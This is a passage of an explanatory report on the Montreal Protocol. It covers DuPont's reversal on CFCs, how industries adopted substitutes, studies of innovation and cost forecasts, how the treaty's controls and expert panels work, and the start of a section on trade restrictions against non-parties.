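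A hole over Antarctica threatened almost nobody directly, but the link to skin cancer made the danger personal, because most people knew what sunburn was and feared cancer. The scholars interviewed by GESDA stress that the resulting story was simple, with one cause, CFCs, and two effects that anyone could grasp. The story was also inaccurate in ways that made it more powerful. The "hole" was a seasonal thinning over a nearly empty continent, and no one had shown that it was exposing people in Europe or North America to more ultraviolet radiation.

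Americans gave up their CFC spray cans a decade before the ozone hole became known, when the only evidence was a hypothesis and some laboratory chemistry. Jehn's summary therefore goes too far in attributing the move away from CFC products to the hole's popular appeal. The timing also contradicts the conventional account, which Pielke sets out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, that scientists first reach certainty and the public then demands action. In 1975 the fear of skin cancer and a cheap alternative on the same shelf were enough to change what shoppers bought. By 1986 the remaining CFCs were in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, where shoppers had no such alternative, so people alarmed by the hole could do little except press their governments to act.

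## Chemical manufacturers, substitutes and the cost of the phase-out

The remaining uses of CFCs could end only if refrigerator makers, car companies and foam producers could buy substitutes. DuPont, the largest seller of CFCs, was also the company best placed to supply them. It sold CFCs under the brand name Freon and owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In thirteen years it went from defending the chemicals to promising to stop making them, and writers on the treaty still disagree about why.

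### The pledge of 1975

On 30 June 1975, the same month that Johnson Wax gave up CFC propellants, DuPont ran an advertisement in the New York Times. The company promised to stop making any fluorocarbon that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard through ozone loss, according to *Du Pont*, an undated case study by campaigners hostile to the company. The promise did not specify who would judge the evidence or how much would be enough.

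Meanwhile, DuPont asked Congress and the federal agencies to wait two or three years for more research. It and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into that research. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont also warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

The campaigners also quote DuPont's chairman as calling the ozone hypothesis "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense" two weeks after the advertisement. That is hard to reconcile with Maxwell and Briscoe's account of Irving Shapiro, the lawyer who became chairman in 1974 and thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting every environmental law was counterproductive. Under him, DuPont worked with Congress on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In 1980 it broke with its own trade association to support the Superfund law,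 which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. The campaigners quote only fragments of the chairman's remark, so it may have been narrower than it looks. But DuPont resisted controls on Freon much as the rest of the industry did. When EPA proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose them.

### Research stopped and restarted

By the late 1970s, DuPont's chemists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company had spent about $70 million on the search in the second half of the decade, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, a study of how companies shaped the treaty after 1987. DuPont stopped funding the search in the early 1980s.

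Richard Heckert, a later chairman of DuPont, said the substitutes could never compete because they cost more. The campaigners say DuPont stopped developing them because it knew, once Ronald Reagan took office, that no regulation was coming. The two explanations amount to the same thing, because an expensive substitute has no buyers while the cheap original is legal, so a company that expects no regulation has no reason to develop one. Other manufacturers made the same calculation and stopped at about the same time.

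In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a systematic review of the evidence. They used models and assumptions close to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization, but allowed for the growth in CFC production that the company's own figures now showed. Almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should not rise further, and senior management agreed. DuPont waited to publish its change of policy until the Alliance announced its support for international limits that September. It also revived its research on substitutes, spending more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

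Maxwell and Briscoe argue that producers knew even a limit at existing levels would eventually mean the end of CFCs, because customers in growing markets would not design new products around a chemical that might run short. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and would accept only a limit that left room for growth.

DuPont was still far from supporting a phase-out. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". EPA wanted to eliminate CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty to thirty.

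### Twenty days in March 1988

On 4 March 1988, Heckert wrote to a group of US senators that DuPont stood by its 1975 promise, but that the evidence did not yet justify dramatic cuts in emissions and that nobody had measured how much CFCs contributed to any change in ozone. The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings on 15 March. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, with a target date of 2000.

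McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. Maxwell and Briscoe do not say whether Heckert knew what was coming when he wrote his letter. As soon as the report was public, McFarland and Steed told the head of the Freon division that the stratosphere would recover only if production fell almost to zero. Senior management agreed in less than a week. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, later testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect "one time that week".

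Falkner doubts that the science left DuPont no choice. By March 1988 the flights over Antarctica had linked the hole to chlorine, but nobody could yet explain the losses the panel had found in the north, and its report prescribed no policy. DuPont could have gone on defending the Montreal limits as a sensible compromise, as most of the industries that used CFCs did. Its competitors found the moment less dramatic, and Mike Harris of ICI said it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually disappear.

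### Why DuPont changed its mind

Maxwell and Briscoe put most weight on profit. The collapse of the American aerosol market had left producers with too many plants, and for more than a decade the price of CFCs rose no faster than inflation. DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. The substitutes, by contrast, were difficult to make and needed plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could compete, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Customers could afford this because the gas is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Joseph Glass, who ran the Freon division, spoke openly of "a tremendous market potential" once regulation removed most of a $3 billion world market.

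In a popular version of this argument, DuPont's patents on CFCs were running out. Mostafa Tolba of UNEP told New Scientist in 1990 that the industry had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. The dates support the officials' account, since chemists first made CFCs in 1928 and any patent on the basic molecules had lapsed decades before 1986. The substitutes were not new molecules either, although a company could still patent better ways of making and using them.

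Profit alone also fails to explain the timing. DuPont had much the same chemistry in 1980 but shelved it, because the new market would exist only if governments closed the old one. DuPont also asked for a transition of twenty to thirty years, which a company eager for the new market is unlikely to have done. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Falkner counts the chemical companies as losers overall, since they gave up a profitable niche and had to pay for the conversion. They did gain influence over how it happened. The expected profits shrank in 1990, when Congress put a windfall tax on CFCs and voted for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production.

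Fear of American rules that would not bind foreign competitors better explains the change in 1986. DuPont had already lost ground to its European rivals after the American aerosol ban, which had not bound them. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont also made its support for the Protocol conditional on assurances from American officials that no clause would give European producers an advantage.

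Reputation mainly affected how DuPont announced its decision in 1988. Its vice-president for external affairs warned colleagues that other producers would publicly leave the business if DuPont did not, and he wanted the company to get most of the credit. Hoechst, the largest German producer, was under more direct pressure. CFCs accounted for about 0.5 per cent of its turnover of some DM 40 billion, and its managers saw no reason to put up with more bad publicity for so small a share. Even so, Hoechst adopted a 1995 phase-out date in April 1989, some months before Greenpeace activists climbed the cranes at its Frankfurt plant.

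Legal liability has the least evidence behind it. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, mention no claim for damages and no legal advice about one. Such a claim would have been hard to bring, because nobody can trace one person's skin cancer to one company's gas.

The remaining explanation is the science. Both of DuPont's policy changes followed new work by the same two scientists, and nothing else explains why a letter of 4 March was out of date by 24 March. But the company had received serious warnings since 1974 and had always treated the uncertainty as a reason to wait. Most likely, the threat of regulation made DuPont willing to accept limits, the prospect of selling substitutes made those limits affordable, and the panel's report determined when the company changed its policy.

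### Customers who did not wait

DuPont planned to replace each CFC with another of its own chemicals. Many of its customers preferred other replacements, and Falkner argues that these customers did much to determine how fast the phase-out went after 1987.

The clearest case is electronics, where manufacturers used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards after soldering. In 1988 it looked like the hardest CFC to give up. Chemical companies warned that it would take longer to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12, and the US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents in its specifications. That same year, AT&T and a small supplier, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients could do the job. Other companies switched to water-based cleaning or changed their soldering process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54 per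 cent between 1988 and 1992, from 276,700 tonnes to 126,500.

Falkner gives several reasons for this speed. Solvent was a tiny part of the value of a finished product. Electronics companies did not depend on the chemical industry as refrigerator makers did, and they were used to changing their methods every few years. An environmental manager at one of them told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that the company preferred to move at its own pace. The decision destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

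European aerosol makers also disappointed their suppliers by choosing hydrocarbon propellants over HCFCs. They had first expected to switch to HCFC-22, which would have needed few changes to their plants. Johnson Wax and others then began advertising "ozone friendly" cans that contained nothing harmful to ozone, and the rest of the industry followed. Hydrocarbons required more initial investment but were cheaper than HCFCs.

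In refrigeration, by contrast, the use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Refrigeration manufacturers had close ties to the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a replacement, at first HCFC-22 and later the greenhouse gas HFC-134a. Hydrocarbons were already an alternative. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build ten refrigerators that ran on them, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 per cent of the German household market. American safety rules in effect kept these models out of the United States.

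DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, when 140 million American cars still had air conditioners that needed them. After lobbying by the car industry, the US government asked DuPont to continue making them for another year.

The Protocol set the same limits on CFCs whatever their use, so the limits alone cannot explain why electronics companies abandoned CFCs so much faster than refrigerator makers did. Falkner concludes that industry adapted to standards set by governments, as the usual account says, but that governments also learned from companies' technology decisions how much further they could tighten the treaty.

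### Whether substitutes already existed

A common explanation for the treaty's success is that replacements for CFCs were already available. Dugoua (2023) tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting patents and scientific papers.

She started with 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts had considered the best candidates, 12 of them from a December 1988 industry study. She then searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for their names. The search was complicated because one molecule can have many names; HCFC-22 alone has 39 others. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules. Few dated from before 1987, and the numbers rose steeply afterwards.

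A general boom in chemical research could have produced the same rise. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. She took these from the American list of hazardous air pollutants, which includes benzene and formaldehyde, and chose the 28 whose numbers had followed the most similar trend before 1987. If the two groups would have continued in parallel without the treaty, any extra growth among the substitutes measures the treaty's effect.

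| Dugoua's estimates of the increase after the treaty | Patents (1988–1992) | Articles (1988–1995) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with 28 pollutants: extra documents per substitute per year | about 21 | about 13 |
| The same, relative to the average before the treaty | almost 400% | 576% |
| Comparison with a weighted blend of pollutants: extra documents per year, all substitutes together | 84 | 49 |
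| The same, as an increase | about 135% | about 177% |

The second method gives smaller figures. It treats the 14 substitutes as a single molecule, so a patent naming several of them counts once, and compares them with a blend of pollutants weighted to match the substitutes' earlier history. Both methods show a large increase beginning about two years after the signing, but its size is uncertain because their estimates differ.

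Monthly patent filings on substitutes rose only gradually after the treaty was signed in September 1987, which suggests that companies had not been keeping earlier research secret until a treaty made it valuable. Dugoua reasoned that if they had, they would have rushed to patent it in the months after the signing, before a competitor did. DuPont and its American rival Allied probably had a head start on a few techniques, because within weeks of the signing they filed some patents that later inventors cited heavily. But 87 per cent of the 566 firms that patented on substitutes after 1987 had never done so before.

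She also checked whether public alarm could have driven the research. Six of the substitutes went only into uses that consumers never see, such as precision cleaning and large industrial chillers. Patents on almost all of these six also rose sharply.

The study is less able to isolate the effect of the agreement signed in Montreal. The Ozone Trends Panel's report and DuPont's announcement came only months later, and both gave companies reasons to work on substitutes but not on benzene. Dugoua says that her estimates include the effects of later amendments and national laws. Her list of molecules also dates from more than a year after the signing, so it may favour molecules that companies had already chosen to develop. On the other hand, a count of patents on 14 chemicals misses inventions such as circuit boards that need no cleaning.

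Her evidence still refutes the claim that substitutes were ready. The molecules existed, chemists had patented some related compounds in the 1930s, and HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production. But in 1987 companies did not know how toxic most of the others were, how to make them cheaply in bulk, or how to adapt equipment to them. Thirteen producers shared the cost of testing toxicity and environmental effects while competing on everything else. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont said production would start by the end of 1990. Dugoua concludes that modest but binding limits pushed companies to do research, and that the results made stricter limits affordable a few years later. She agrees with Falkner that companies' progress helped governments tighten the treaty, but she credits the treaty with starting that progress.

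### Forecast and actual costs

If the treaty produced so much innovation, earlier forecasts of its cost should have been too high, and some were. The best check is *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000), which compared two American forecasts with what happened. The research organisation RAND published one in May 1986, sixteen months before the treaty was signed, and EPA published the other in August 1988, eleven months after the signing.

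Hammitt inferred the marginal cost, the cost of giving up one more kilogram, from market prices. A company that stops buying a CFC when the price reaches $7 a kilogram has presumably found a way to do without it for less. As the US government issued fewer permits for CFCs, the price rose, and each new price indicated the cost of the next cut.

| Forecast | Substance | Forecast marginal cost compared with the actual cost |
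|---|---|---|
| RAND, May 1986 | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | far too high |
| RAND, May 1986 | CFC-113 | slightly too low |
| EPA, August 1988 | CFCs in general | too low |

People usually remember RAND's error, which was to overestimate the cost of phasing out CFC-11 and CFC-12. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), summarising an earlier draft of Hammitt's work in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, note that intense research on substitutes took place between RAND's forecast and EPA's, which RAND could hardly have foreseen. EPA then underestimated the cost. Of its hopeful and pessimistic scenarios, only the pessimistic one came close for the cuts of 40 to 60 per cent that Americans made in 1990 and 1991. Hammitt attributes part of EPA's error to the treaty itself, because governments brought the deadlines forward after EPA had made its estimates, and a faster phase-out costs more.

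The result for CFC-113 is surprising, because electronics companies gave up this solvent so quickly. The draft had found RAND's forecast for it about right, and the published study found the forecast a little low. Either way, the most impressive conversion of any sector was no cheaper than expected. A likely explanation is that manufacturers could afford to switch quickly even if the change was expensive, because solvent was such a small part of the cost of a circuit board, and that they had good reason to switch before supplies ran short.

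Harrington and colleagues looked at 25 environmental and safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for twelve and too low for six. Unexpected inventions explain many of the overestimates. Another cause is that companies complain when a regulator's estimate is too low but not when it is too high, so officials mostly revise estimates upward.

Hammitt's study covers only marginal costs in the United States. Forecasts of the total cost vary widely. One forecast, in the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992), put the cost of a complete phase-out at about $2.0 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide. It assumed that HCFCs would cost twice as much as CFCs and HFCs three times as much, well below the five to ten times that DuPont had once expected.

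The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published a much higher estimate before the American phase-out took effect in 1996. *The High Cost Of Cool* forecast a cost of $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. That is roughly $4 billion to $10 billion a year, or two to five times the Academies' figure for the whole country. The institute was right to focus on this sector, because the owners of existing cars and cooling systems had no cheap alternative. Even its upper figure would not reverse the conclusion of the White House economists in 1987, who had put the benefits of the first cuts at about 100 times their cost.

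### Disputing the science after 1988

Until 1988 most of the organised doubt about ozone depletion came from the industry. DuPont said in 1979 that nobody had ever detected a loss of ozone, which was true at the time, and the Alliance was still calling the science too uncertain for action in 1986. Once DuPont had committed itself to substitutes, it had a strong reason to want CFCs phased out. In 1991 its executives showed the head of the EPA new measurements from flights over the Arctic and urged him to speed up the timetable. People outside the industry, among them writers at free-market think tanks, took over the case against the science.

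One of their arguments was that industry might have contributed little to ozone loss, because volcanoes give off hydrogen chloride and the amount of ozone varies with the seasons, the weather and the solar cycle. Chemists had good answers to both points. Rain removes most volcanic hydrogen chloride before it reaches the stratosphere, whereas Lovelock's measurements in the early 1970s had shown that nearly all the CFCs released by then were still in the air. Volcanoes also could not easily explain why stratospheric chlorine had increased over the past century, since they had been erupting long before then. As for natural variation, the Ozone Trends Panel had already allowed for the solar cycle when it found the northern losses, and the flights of 1987 had tied the Antarctic loss to chlorine.

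Later critics accepted that some depletion had occurred but called the treaty an overreaction. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, also published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Lieberman argued more than ten years after the Protocol that the threat had been "far less serious and imminent" than its supporters had claimed. The Antarctic record contradicts him on timing, because the loss there came decades earlier than any official forecast and was many times larger. His other complaint, that the phase-out was expensive, has more support. Advocates who call it nearly free are usually thinking of RAND's forecast for CFC-11 and CFC-12, and Hammitt found that EPA's later cost estimates had been too low.

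## How the controls are set and tightened

Between 1987 and 1992 the parties replaced the original requirement to halve CFC production with a phase-out and extended the controls to several more families of chemicals. They did this without negotiating a new treaty, because the Protocol includes procedures for revising its limits and requires regular expert reports on whether those limits are strict enough.

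### What the treaty counts

The treaty limits production and consumption because governments can add these up from factory and customs records, whereas nobody can meter the gas that leaks from millions of refrigerators. *Article 3*, the current treaty text from the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that serves the parties), sets out how each party calculates its figures. For every substance in a group, the party multiplies the tonnes it produced by the substance's ODP, then adds up the results. It does the same for imports and exports, and uses these weighted totals to calculate consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

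The unit is the ODP-tonne, the amount of a substance that destroys as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11. Suppose a country makes and uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with an ODP of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, with an ODP of 0.8. Its total is 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 ODP-tonnes. A 50 per cent cut would reduce that to 70 ODP-tonnes.

The country chooses how to meet the limit. It can halve its use of both chemicals. It can give up CFC-113 entirely, which saves 40 ODP-tonnes, and cut CFC-11 by only 30 tonnes. Or it can keep all its CFC-113 and only 30 tonnes of CFC-11. This flexibility helped after 1988, because every tonne of CFC-113 that electronics companies stopped using left more of the national allowance for refrigerator makers, who were slower to change.

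A country can offset one substance against another only within the same group. Halons form a group of their own, so a country cannot keep more of them by cutting CFCs further. Halon 1301 has an ODP of 10, so without this rule a country could have given up one tonne of it and kept ten more tonnes of CFC-11.

Under the London Amendment, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), production excludes feedstock, recycled gas, and anything a party destroys by an approved method. Consumption excludes gas inside imported finished products, so the country that filled a refrigerator counts the refrigerant, and the country that imports the refrigerator does not. The figures therefore record when a chemical enters the economy, and much of it may reach the air only decades later.

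Under the original rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, producing countries could also exceed their production limit by 10 per cent of their 1986 output, or 15 per cent once the halving took effect, to supply developing countries or to replace production from a plant that closed in another country. A country that made 1,000 ODP-tonnes in 1986 could therefore make 650 at the final stage, although its own users could have no more than half of their 1986 consumption. Countries with small industries could transfer production allowances to one another, and the London Amendment extended this right to all parties. The European Community's members could meet the consumption limits jointly.

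All these limits are minimums, and any party may set stricter ones. The United States did so in July 1992 with a rule to phase out methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent, by 2002. The treaty's deadline was then 2005.

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the treaty in two ways. An adjustment changes the size or timing of the cuts for a substance the treaty already controls, or corrects its ODP. An amendment adds substances or duties.

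A proposed adjustment must be circulated at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and it must draw on the experts' assessments. The parties first try to reach consensus and can vote if that fails. Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour also had to represent at least half of all the parties' consumption. A few large consumers could therefore have blocked any change.

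In London the parties replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of the Article 5 parties (developing countries with later deadlines) and of all other parties. If 100 Article 5 parties and 50 others vote, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the total, or 100 votes, including at least 51 from the first group and 26 from the second. Neither group can impose a timetable on the other, even though the developing countries in this example have two-thirds of the votes by themselves.

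Once adopted, an adjustment is "binding on all Parties", including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the depositary, the UN office that keeps the treaty, notifies the parties. A treaty binds only states that consent to it, and a state consents to the adjustment procedure when it ratifies the Protocol. It cannot then opt out of an adjustment without leaving the treaty. Governments could accept this because adjustments apply only to chemicals they have already agreed to limit, and because in practice they have at least a year's warning.

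Adjustments have the advantage of taking effect quickly. The London adjustments were adopted on 29 June 1990 and entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). No parliament had to approve them first, unless national law required it.

The 1987 text used a similar device for its final stage. The 50 per cent cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

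The parties have never held such a vote. In July 2026 the head of the Secretariat hoped that a dispute over committee seats would not lead to the treaty's first vote, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), and the parties settled it by acclamation. The voting rule may still matter, since a government that knows it could lose has a reason to bargain. But the habit of consensus lets a few reluctant countries delay decisions, and proposals often return to the agenda year after year.

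An amendment also needs a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, but each state must then ratify it, and it binds only those that do. A state therefore doesn't have to give up a chemical it never agreed to control, but the parties have different obligations for years. By July 2026, 197 of the 198 parties had ratified every amendment up to 1999. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers HFCs, had 174 ratifications by August 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026).

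### The sequence from 1990 to 2007

The parties usually used both procedures at the same meeting. In London, for example, they tightened the limits on the original CFCs by adjustment and added new substances by amendment.

| Meeting | Added by amendment | Changed by adjustment | Evidence or problem behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| London 1990 | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform; the Multilateral Fund | Original CFCs: from a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out by 2000 | Ozone losses over the northern temperate zone; proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole |
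| Copenhagen 1992 | HCFCs, HBFCs (bromine compounds related to HCFCs), methyl bromide | CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform: end of 1995. Halons: end of 1993 | New measurements of ozone loss; faster progress on substitutes |
| Vienna 1995 | Nothing | Lower cap on HCFCs; limits on methyl bromide in developing countries | New expert assessments, including a lower ODP for methyl bromide |
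| Montreal 1997 | Licences for imports and exports | Tighter existing schedules | Smuggling of CFCs |
| Beijing 1999 | Bromochloromethane; further HCFC controls; reports on methyl bromide used in quarantine | Terms for methyl bromide | A bromine compound outside the treaty's lists; poor data on quarantine use |
| Montreal 2007 | Nothing | HCFC phase-out ten years earlier: 2020 in industrial countries, 2030 in developing ones, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment | Growing HCFC use in developing countries; a panel study of further measures |

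The deadlines for CFCs, halons and solvents in the table are those for industrial countries. Developing countries got later ones.

Methyl chloroform shows how quickly a schedule could change. The London Amendment froze its use from 1993 and required cuts of 30 per cent by 1995 and 70 per cent by 2000, with a phase-out in 2005. This schedule was slower than the one for CFCs, partly because methyl chloroform does much less damage per kilogram. But the amendment required the parties to consider in 1992 whether a faster schedule was feasible. When they met in Copenhagen that November, they moved the phase-out from 2005 to 1996.

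The HCFC cap was based partly on past CFC consumption, because HCFCs were replacing CFCs and a freeze at past HCFC levels would have blocked the replacement. The Copenhagen formula capped each industrial country's HCFC consumption at its 1989 level plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, all in ODP-tonnes. In Vienna the parties lowered the 3.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. For a country that consumed 10,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs and 200 of HCFCs in 1989, this would have lowered the cap from 510 to 480.

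At the same meeting they lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops, from 0.7 to 0.6. Methyl bromide is the only substance in its group, so the new value reduced a country's baseline and its current total in the same proportion and did not make the required cuts any easier.

The last column of the table is the least certain. The parties routinely state that their decisions rest on the expert assessments, as the treaty requires, so these statements are little help in identifying which findings persuaded them. Commercial interests also played a part. EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances* attributes the faster American timetable of 1993 to scientific findings and to petitions from both environmental and industry groups.

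### How the assessment panels work

The assessments come from three panels of experts. The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) studies the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP) studies the effects of ultraviolet radiation, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies what can replace the controlled chemicals and at what cost. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. The parties decide who sits on the panels and what the panels must examine.

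UNEP set up the first panels in 1988, according to *Assessment Panels*, a history by the Secretariat. There were four at first because technology and economics had separate panels. The parties approved them at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, and created a working group to combine the four reports into one. UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) shows that the group met in Nairobi that August and was also instructed to recommend amendments. The London decisions followed ten months later.

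The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) does most of its work through five technical options committees, which cover refrigeration and air conditioning, foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, and medical and chemical uses. More than 150 volunteers serve on the panel and its committees. Governments nominate TEAP members and the committees' co-chairs, and the parties appoint them for fixed terms. In 2025, for example, the parties reappointed one co-chair of the methyl bromide committee for four years and the other for two, according to a decision published by the Ozone Secretariat. The co-chairs appoint the other committee members in consultation with TEAP.

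Between the main assessments, the parties send the panels narrower questions. One question, decided in 2026, concerned a patented method of destroying waste gases with a steam plasma arc, on which Canada had submitted information. The medical and chemicals committee found that the method resembled others on the approved list but belonged in its own category, and suggested that the parties consider approving it. At the July meeting in Bangkok, the American delegation asked whether anyone was using the technology, and the committee replied that the submission did not include this information. Delegates sent a draft decision to the full meeting of the parties in Kigali, which approved the method that November.

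The panels have less influence over what the parties choose to study. In Bangkok, Lesotho asked for information from SAP and TEAP on nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty, but it later withdrew the request. The parties also do not have to accept the panels' answers. TEAP first estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Donor countries thought the assumptions were too generous, and the parties agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

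### Engineers from the industries concerned

Many TEAP experts have worked for companies that make or use the controlled chemicals, because atmospheric scientists can measure how much ozone a chemical destroys but cannot judge whether a factory could do without it. In 2026 the fire suppression committee told the parties that aircraft designs now in production would depend on halon 1301 for at least 50 more years, but that supplies would run out around 2035. Few people outside aviation and fire protection could produce such an estimate. Companies also benefit because their engineers learn what others have tried and can warn governments about deadlines the companies cannot meet.

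However, engineers may protect their employers. An engineer whose company still sells the old chemical can report that no alternative is ready, and one whose company sells a replacement can favour it over a cheaper competitor. For example, a panel that took advice only from refrigerator makers with close ties to the chemical companies could easily have overlooked hydrocarbons.

The parties have several safeguards. Members must declare their interests. Governments use a standard nomination form and a published list of the expertise that TEAP lacks. The Secretariat posts the forms for nominees to the panel itself so that other parties can examine them. TEAP reports each year on how it has followed its terms of reference. Most important, the panel only advises, and delegates question it in open session.

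These safeguards do more to reveal conflicts of interest than to remove them. Volunteers normally need a salary from another source, and a company with money at stake has more reason than most employers to pay for their time. Openness also works only if delegates know enough to ask the right questions, and many small countries have no specialist of their own.

A dispute in Bangkok shows how hard it is to separate technical advice from policy. TEAP warned that broad restrictions on PFAS, a large class of persistent fluorine compounds, could limit the supply of alternatives to controlled substances, and it called for countries to align their rules. Chemical producers would welcome that advice. After questions from the European Union, which is preparing PFAS rules, TEAP insisted that it was "policy neutral". The warning may well be correct, since aircraft makers will not commit to one halon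 substitute until they know whether regulators will allow it. But asking governments to align their rules goes beyond describing the technology.

In the same week TEAP conceded to the American delegation that its consultation on reorganising the committees might have been biased, because it had asked the committees themselves whether they needed to change. The parties had considered a reorganisation in 2025 and decided that the time was not right. In Kigali in November 2026 they agreed on several changes:

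- They will restructure the medical and chemicals committee, which TEAP had proposed to split into two formal subcommittees.
- The methyl bromide and foams committees will normally report only every two years.
- Some technical meetings in person will take place less often, and TEAP will present its progress report online.

The changes respond to workload and cost. TEAP had complained of both, and the Secretariat expected its cash reserves to fall below the required level by 2031. The changes do little about conflicts of interest. The move to less frequent reports on methyl bromide is also poorly timed, because the chemical's concentration in the air has stopped falling while farmers and shippers still use it for quarantine.

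### Haas and his critics

In the early 1990s the political scientist Peter Haas offered an influential explanation of the treaty. He argued that a transnational network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, which he called an epistemic community, had pushed governments towards strong controls. He explained to GESDA that members of such a community agree on the science and also share values and policy goals. He contrasted them with government-appointed experts, who in his view tend to give the advice that policymakers want.

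Part of the history fits this account. Within months of publishing their hypothesis in 1974, Molina and Rowland called for a ban, years before governments began to negotiate a treaty. The network even included a DuPont scientist, Mack McFarland, who served on the Ozone Trends Panel.

The negotiations before 1987 fit this account less well, because agreement on the chemistry evidently did not produce agreement on what to do. British and American officials could read the same papers, yet their governments took opposite sides. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences accepted the hypothesis but still advised delay.

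Karen Litfin based her criticism of Haas on this gap in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that scientific knowledge does not determine policy by itself, and that much depends on the intermediaries who select and frame it for politicians. For example, EPA argued that only an 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. This argument was much easier to defend than the fluctuating forecasts of ozone loss, and it gave negotiators a specific number to demand. Litfin's account explains why the same evidence supported different positions, but framing alone cannot explain why the American position prevailed inside the Reagan administration, where a cost-benefit study and the fear of one-sided regulation also mattered.

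In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson put more weight on official assessments than on individual scientists or their network. He also argued that the technology panel sped up the phase-out because its engineers solved problems together and then told governments what had become possible. DuPont's reversal within days of the Ozone Trends Panel's report supports his first point. The Academy's reports from 1976 to 1984 were just as official, but their changing estimates mostly weakened the case for action, while the later panel could report measured losses.

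His claim about technology is harder to test, because companies had their own reasons to innovate. AT&T and Petroferm announced their substitute for CFC-113 in 1988, before the technology panel's first report. The panel is very unlikely to have caused that discovery, but it gave other companies a way to learn about it and gave governments an independent reason to believe an earlier deadline was realistic.

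Haas's distinction between independent and appointed experts also seems too sharp for the panels. Governments choose the panels' members and set their questions, yet TEAP's estimate for the Multilateral Fund in 2026 was far higher than the donor governments wanted.

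## Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty

The Protocol's limits bind only the countries that ratify it. A country that stayed outside could go on making and using CFCs and still benefit from every cut the members made, because the ozone layer is a public good that protects all countries, including those that do nothing to preserve it. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A government that cuts CFCs bears the whole cost of its cuts but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it does best if other countries cut and it does not. If every government reasons this way, nobody cuts and all are worse off.

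Countries outside the treaty could also undo some of what the members achieved. A kilogram of CFC-11 does the same damage wherever it escapes. If members closed their plants, producers could open new ones in a nonmember country and ship the gas, or refrigerators containing it, back to their old customers. Economists call this shift in production "leakage".

The drafters tried to address both problems in Article 4, which restricts trade between parties and non-parties. Earlier environmental treaties had also restricted trade, but according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the Protocol was the first to do so as part of such a broad set of policies against a global problem.

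### The bans on chemicals

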